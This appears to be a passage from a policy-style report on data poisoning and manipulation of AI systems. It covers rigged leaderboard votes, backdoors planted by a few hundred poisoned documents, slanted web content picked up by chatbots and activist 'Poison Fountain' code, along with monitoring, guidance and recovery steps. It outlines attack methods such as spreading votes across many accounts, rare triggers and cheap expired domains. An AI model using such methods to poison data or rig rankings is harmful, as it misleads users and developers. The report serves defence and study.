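Even a very improbable voting record can be sincere. Suppose a model normally wins 55% of its matches, and one account votes for it 20 times out of 20. An average voter would do this about once in 156,000 sets of 20 votes, but someone who prefers the model's style 80% of the time would do it about once in 87. If the site has many such fans, most accounts with this record may be honest.

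Comparing groups of accounts can reveal manipulation that is not visible in any single account. An attacker with 1,000 accounts may cast only five votes from each, too few to look strange. The operator can compare new accounts with established ones, and apply the timing tests used to detect coordinated social media accounts. If a model wins 55% of 1,000 votes from established users and 70% of 1,000 votes from new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to a product launch that attracted the model's admirers.

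Min and colleagues tested a filter that removes votes for the weaker model when the stronger model's expected win rate exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 70%, their attacks still raised the target model by at least six places, down from nine or ten with a looser filter. The filter would also discard every honest vote for the weaker model, about 30% of the votes in those matches if the expected win rate is 70%. The stronger model would then appear to win every time, which would reinforce the existing ranking.

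Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving groups of prompts equal weight, so that a flood of Hungarian questions cannot dominate the result. This protects speakers of other languages, but it gives each vote in a small language far more influence, so an attacker could target a language with only 20 matches. Requiring a minimum number of votes per group would reduce this risk, but it would exclude the smallest languages.

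### Public votes and private tests

A private test can serve as the trusted reference set for a leaderboard. The tester keeps the prompts secret, chooses the judges and compares their preferences with the public ratings. A model that does much better on the public leaderboard than in the private test may have benefited from rigging, but it may also have learned what casual voters like.

Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in expert evaluation, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward confident language, heavy formatting and emojis even when the answer is wrong. According to Surge, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for the leaderboard, and this version answered a question about the time with a long, decorated list. Two judges choosing at random between two answers would disagree about half the time, so Surge's figure suggests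 that its judges and the public valued different things, but it is not evidence of rigging.

Private tests also need to be large to confirm close rankings. With 500 comparisons between two models, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, or 30 rating points. Only 25 points separated first place from twentieth in September 2026, so such a test could not confirm the order of the top twenty. Checking a 10-point lead would take about 4,600 comparisons. A smaller test is still useful for spotting a weak model that has climbed a long way, or a sudden change in the gap between public and private results.

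Private tests also have weaknesses. Arena, quoted by IT之家, argues that a fixed test stops working once a model recognises it. The tester can make recognition harder by regularly replacing some of the questions.

### Why a state might want the votes

No public evidence shows that a state or proxy has rigged an AI leaderboard or poisoned a chatbot through user ratings. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt by anyone to manipulate the ranking. That is only mildly reassuring, because their checks would miss a careful attacker.

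Companies have the more obvious motive. Fleisig and colleagues note that rankings affect users' choices, publicity, funding and revenue. A state could want the same advantages for its own country's models, especially if foreign ministries and companies use leaderboards to choose which models to consider. A model shortlisted because of rigged votes could bring a political slant or a backdoor into an organisation that would otherwise have ignored the model. A state could also lower a rival model's position, or let people discover the rigging so that they stop trusting the rankings.

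However, a developer can often raise its model's rank legally by training it to please voters, which makes covert voting less attractive. Buyers can reduce the reward for both tactics by treating closely rated models as tied. Under the rating formula, the model ranked twentieth in September would still have won about 46% of its matches against the leader. A ministry choosing between these two models would learn more from testing them on its own documents and checking their security than from comparing their ranks.

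## What the cases share and what monitoring sees in each

The false material enters at a different point in each of the eight cases, so a check that works well in one may detect nothing in another.

| Case | Point of entry | Technique | Grade of evidence | Clearest warning sign | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | Training text from the web | Data poisoning that plants a backdoor | Laboratory | Oddities that the documents share | An unknown trigger in text that reads normally |
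| Pravda network | Retrieved documents, perhaps also training text | Slanted text in bulk, most effective where other sources are lacking | Documented operation; effect through training unproven | Links to known sites; the same text on many sites | Claims that a trusted site has repeated |
| Associative poisoning | Training data | False correlation planted in the data | Laboratory | Two features that occur together more or less often than in a reference set | Features that nobody has labelled |
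| Olympic Destroyer | A file that analysts' software examines | False correlation through planted evidence | Documented operation | A header that contradicts the code | A forgery with no contradictions |
| Chinese counter-AI plans | Sensors | Decoys, noise and junk data | Doctrine and exercises | Sensors that disagree | Decoys that deceive every sensor |
| Floods and slow drift | Inboxes, alert queues, live data | Chaff; gradual poisoning | Documented for Operation Overload, laboratory for drift | Alerts with a common origin; growth since a fixed baseline | A real attack that resembles the chaff; drift as slow as honest growth |
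| Romania's 2024 election | Reactions on TikTok | Metric manipulation | Documented coordination; Russian direction and effect on votes unproven | The same accounts acting together repeatedly | Volunteers who follow instructions look like bots |
| Leaderboards and user ratings | Votes and ratings | Metric manipulation; poisoning through feedback | Laboratory | A gap between public and private results | A few votes from each of many accounts |

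The documented operations used cruder methods than the experiments. Copying a file header, republishing articles and buying likes require no mathematics. NIST's 2025 catalogue (Vassilev et al.) reports a similar pattern in phishing. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, and identified 100 as deliberate attempts to deceive it. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. But crude attacks are easier to find, so the undetected operations are probably more sophisticated than the known ones.

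### Cheap to cause, expensive to check

Outsiders can often add false material for very little money. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, estimates that about $1,000 is often enough to buy the expired domains needed to poison a dataset effectively, and that $60 can be enough for COYO-700M, a large collection of images with captions. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the page's claims.

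Those prices cover only getting material into a system, and achieving a particular result can cost far more. The campaign for Georgescu, for example, involved $381,000 in payments to real users.

Checking takes the most time when a person has to judge every item. In the base-rate example, reviewing the alarms took about 850 hours. Checking is much faster when one finding covers many items. For example, once VIGINUM had identified the technical features the Pravda sites shared, a chatbot operator could block the whole group with one list. Defenders should therefore look for what suspicious items have in common before assigning anyone to read them one by one.

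### Harm spread over many items

A single vote, fake like or doctored portrait has almost no effect, so some defences that test items separately fail. NIST describes one that adds each example to the training set in turn and leaves it out if the model's accuracy falls. Suppose 1,000 poisoned emails each lower a spam filter's accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, or 5 points together. On a test set of 10,000 emails, the smallest measurable change is one email classified differently, or 0.01 points, so the defence could miss all 1,000 poisoned emails. It also misses backdoors, because they barely affect accuracy.

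Many filters look for examples that differ from others with the same label, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. An attacker can evade these filters by making the differences smaller, but each item then has less effect on the model, so the attacker needs more items. These are likely to share accounts, hosting, wording or timing. A filter that misses much of the poison can therefore still be worth running, because it pushes attackers towards quantities that group comparisons can detect.

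The 250-document backdoor largely avoids this trade-off because its trigger is rare. Olympic Destroyer also avoided it because a single forged file was enough. A defender who has only one file to examine has to look for contradictions inside it.

### References beyond the attacker's reach

Almost every warning sign in the table comes from comparing suspect data with something else, such as a trusted reference set, an old baseline, another sensor or a private test. The comparison works only if the attacker has not influenced both sides. An attacker can influence both without a break-in, for example when a detector retrains on data the attacker helped produce.

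The NSA recommends recording the origin of data, and every later change to it, in a signed, append-only database. An attacker who gets in later then cannot secretly rewrite the history. The database does not protect against data that was false when it arrived, so its owner still needs an independent source for the most important facts.

### Speed, access and reversibility

Attacks through retrieval or fake reactions can work within hours, so defenders need someone on duty to catch them. The title of Schneier's post refers to training data, but the hot-dog claims spread so quickly that retrieval is the more likely explanation. Slower attacks, such as poisoning training data, leave more time for checks, but it is harder to establish when they began.

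In several cases, the attackers needed no special access, because anyone can publish a website, email a newsroom, react to a video or rate a chatbot's answer. Associative poisoning requires more access, because the attacker has to supply a substantial share of a dataset. Corrupting a military training set probably requires an insider, but a decoy only has to be placed where a sensor will observe it. The makers of Olympic Destroyer had to break into networks to disrupt the Games, but they didn't need to do so to mislead the analysts.

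Whether an operator can undo the harm depends less on the technique than on what people have already done with the output. An operator can block a website or recalculate a ranking within a day, but nobody can recall a shell fired at the wrong target. Romania annulled its election and voted again about five months later, but it could not restore the conditions of the first vote.

### The same bad data from different sources

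Activists also poison data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026. It offers website owners an almost endless supply of code to hide in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers may collect it. The code contains logic errors and other bugs meant to damage models trained on it. The project regards machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and openly says that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. At launch, it was unclear how many website owners would take part and whether developers could easily filter out the code.

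Poison Fountain has declared its intent, but a developer who finds buggy code in a web crawl cannot tell from the code whether it is the project's work, a beginner's homework or a state's attempt to copy the method. A hybrid actor could also join such a project and use the activists as cover, though no public evidence shows that one has.

People may disagree about what to call an act even when they know who did it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that posts in a Reddit community with 46,000 followers led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, for a time, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit left the community alone because it considered the posts obvious satire. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that the technique resembles what companies do to get their products into chatbots' answers: "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand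 campaign". TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls data poisoning a form of protest and a real security concern.

Some attackers are motivated by hatred and need no state backing. According to Cinà and colleagues, extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

Neglect can produce the same symptoms as an attack. NSA describes a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres without adjusting the model. In another NSA example, employees start opening unfamiliar files after two organisations merge, and a security system mistakes this for an intrusion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that both hostile and innocent causes can affect a model, its inputs or its training data. Finding the fault therefore doesn't show whether anyone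 caused it deliberately.

Defenders can get evidence of whether a problem was an attack or an accident by fixing the weakness and watching what happens next. An attacker may adapt to the fix, whereas a mistake in units does not return in a new form. Adaptation therefore suggests a deliberate opponent, but it does not identify which one. If nothing more happens, that is only weak evidence of an accident, because attackers also give up or move to another target.

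Repairs can usually go ahead without knowing who was responsible. Accusing a state requires evidence from outside the poisoned data, such as payment records, proof of who controlled the servers, or planning documents.

### Outdated data and the Minab school strike

Bad data can contribute to serious harm even when nobody is known to have tampered with it. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. US forces used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system in the war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,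 Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The public record therefore does not establish what part AI played in the strike.

If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, many checks against poisoning would not have helped. A cryptographic hash can confirm that a record has not changed since someone filed it, and a digital signature can confirm who filed it. A record that was once true but is now false passes both checks. To catch it, an organisation has to store the date someone last verified each entry, and refuse to act on important entries that are too old. Trusted reference sets need the same care, because they can go out of date even if attackers never reach them.

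### What official guidance asks for

NIST's catalogue is most useful for attacks on what a model learns, which it sorts by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. It describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and notes that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. A defence that worked against a patch in the corner of a photograph may fail when the trigger is a topic or a style of writing.

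Some defences in the catalogue come with a mathematical guarantee. One divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote, so each poisoned example can affect only one model. If 1,001 models vote 800 to 201 for the right answer, 250 poisoned documents could change at most 250 votes, and the right answer would still win by 550 to 451. An attacker would need at least 300 documents to reverse the result. But each model learns from only about a thousandth of the data, which lowers accuracy, and the method suits a choice between a few labels much better than a chatbot's free-form answers.

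NSA's guidance is more practical, and much of it fits the cases in the table. It suggests that Wikipedia counter edits timed for its snapshots by copying pages in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. It also tells developers to treat user feedback as strictly as other training data, which is sensible given the experiments with poisoned ratings.

NSA's rule for telling natural drift from an attack is less reliable. According to NSA, slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That fits a flood of false alerts, but the Boiling Frog attack raised traffic by only 5% a week, and a dormant backdoor causes no change until the trigger appears. The rule can also raise a false alarm, since the switch from miles to kilometres is abrupt but not malicious. An operator should use the speed of a change to decide what to investigate first,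 but not to decide whether an attack took place.

The NSA also suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who has bought one expired domain, but it would do little against the Pravda network's many domains and could even favour a campaign that republishes everything. Developers need to count independent origins, which is harder than counting sites.

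The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. This works for rigged votes and should weaken an association between common features. In the experiments with rare triggers, however, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the amount of clean text. Adding clean data may therefore protect least against rare-trigger attacks, which need the fewest documents.

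The NSA recommends that companies using someone else's model ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This encourages developers to keep records and check for poisoned data, but an honest developer could still certify a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The guidance also focuses on data that organisations store and use for training, so it offers little help against decoys, forged clues or faked popularity.

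*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and the poisoning of ready-made model components. Article 15 also requires safeguards against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The weekly retraining in the Abilene experiment had a similar weakness.

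These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from their original deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

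Even then, Article 15 will cover few of the cases in the table. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate provisions, and the investigation of TikTok's conduct in the Romanian election is under the Digital Services Act. Article 15 would matter more for a detector that helps keep a power grid safe, because the Act can class such a component as high-risk. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves much for the standards to define, and they are still unfinished.

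### After an alarm

An operator who suspects poisoning should stop the system from learning and quarantine the suspect data. Quarantine is better than deletion because investigators may need the data and most alarms may be false. The NSA advises developers to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check, and then to audit the whole database. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails that show who changed what, so that the operator can restrict a suspicious contributor's access. In a retrieval system, blocking the source may be enough to stop the immediate harm.

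The next option is to return to an earlier version. This takes little time if the operator has kept old versions and knows when the trouble began. If the operator has the versions but doesn't know when the trouble began, testing can narrow it down. Suppose an operator has 64 versions in date order, the latest behaves wrongly, and an older version outside this set is known to be clean. The operator tests a version from the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the first bad version, and repeats the process with the rest. Finding the first bad version takes six tests, because 2⁶ = 64.

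This search works only if the test reliably reveals the fault and the fault persists once it appears. Even then, the version just before the visible fault may already contain the poison. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poison entered during pretraining, but the backdoor first showed clearly during post-training on clean data. An operator should use the test to find the first visible symptom, and the provenance records to find the last version trained without the suspect data.

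Going back to an earlier version leaves the system out of date. A spam filter from last spring does not recognise this autumn's spam, and an old industrial detector may flag normal wear as a fault. The operator can reduce these errors by adding back later data from sources that are not under suspicion.

Retraining without the poisoned data is more thorough, but the operator has to find that data first. If some of it remains, the new model may learn the same behaviour again. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the responsible training examples.

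The computing cost of retraining depends heavily on the model's size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The estimates below assume a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens: 2 × 10²² operations ≈ 14,000 chip-hours ≈ $35,000

520 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens: 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations ≈ 24 million chip-hours ≈ $60 million

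These figures cover one pretraining run and leave out staff, post-training, failed attempts and the search for the poisoned data. The larger estimate is a million times the $60 that NSA gives as the lowest price of an effective attack on an image collection. An attacker can spend far less than a developer stands to lose, but nobody has shown that $60 is enough to put a lasting backdoor in a language model of that size.

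Operators can sometimes repair a model for less. NIST lists fine-tuning and pruning, which removes parts of the network. Another method, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the trigger. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that labels any dog with a yellow sticker a parrot. A program searches for a change to the image that produces the label "parrot". With a clean model, it has to alter nearly the whole picture, but with the poisoned one, adding the sticker is enough. The operator can then retrain the model on correctly labelled dogs with stickers, or remove stickers from incoming pictures. An attacker who expects this can make the search harder by adding to the poisoned data some correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger. Hershkovitz calls such repairs immature and costly, so an operator should test a repaired model as carefully as a new one.

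### Working with reduced confidence

Some operators cannot switch a system off while they investigate. Hershkovitz advises governments to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. A simple estimate can help to decide what the system may still do. Suppose that it gives the right answer 95% of the time if it is clean and 50% of the time if it is poisoned, and that investigators put the chance of poisoning at 20%:

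0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

An accuracy of 86% may be good enough for deciding which documents an analyst reads first, but not for choosing a target. The average can also be misleading, because an attacker chooses where the errors fall. A system that identifies 99 ordinary ships correctly but misidentifies the only warship is 99% accurate. The operator should therefore restrict a suspect system according to the harm a mistake could do, and require independent confirmation for the most serious decisions. Confirmation from a second copy of the same model, or from another model trained on the same suspect data, is not independent.

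People who receive the system's output also need to know when it is in doubt. Otherwise an analyst may pass on a doubtful answer as a finding, and the next reader will treat it as confirmed. But an operator who abandons a sound system after every false alarm gives attackers another way to do damage.

It helps to agree in advance on what would restore trust. If a system passes 300 independent tests without an error, its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. The tests cannot cover an unknown trigger, so irreversible decisions should still need independent confirmation.
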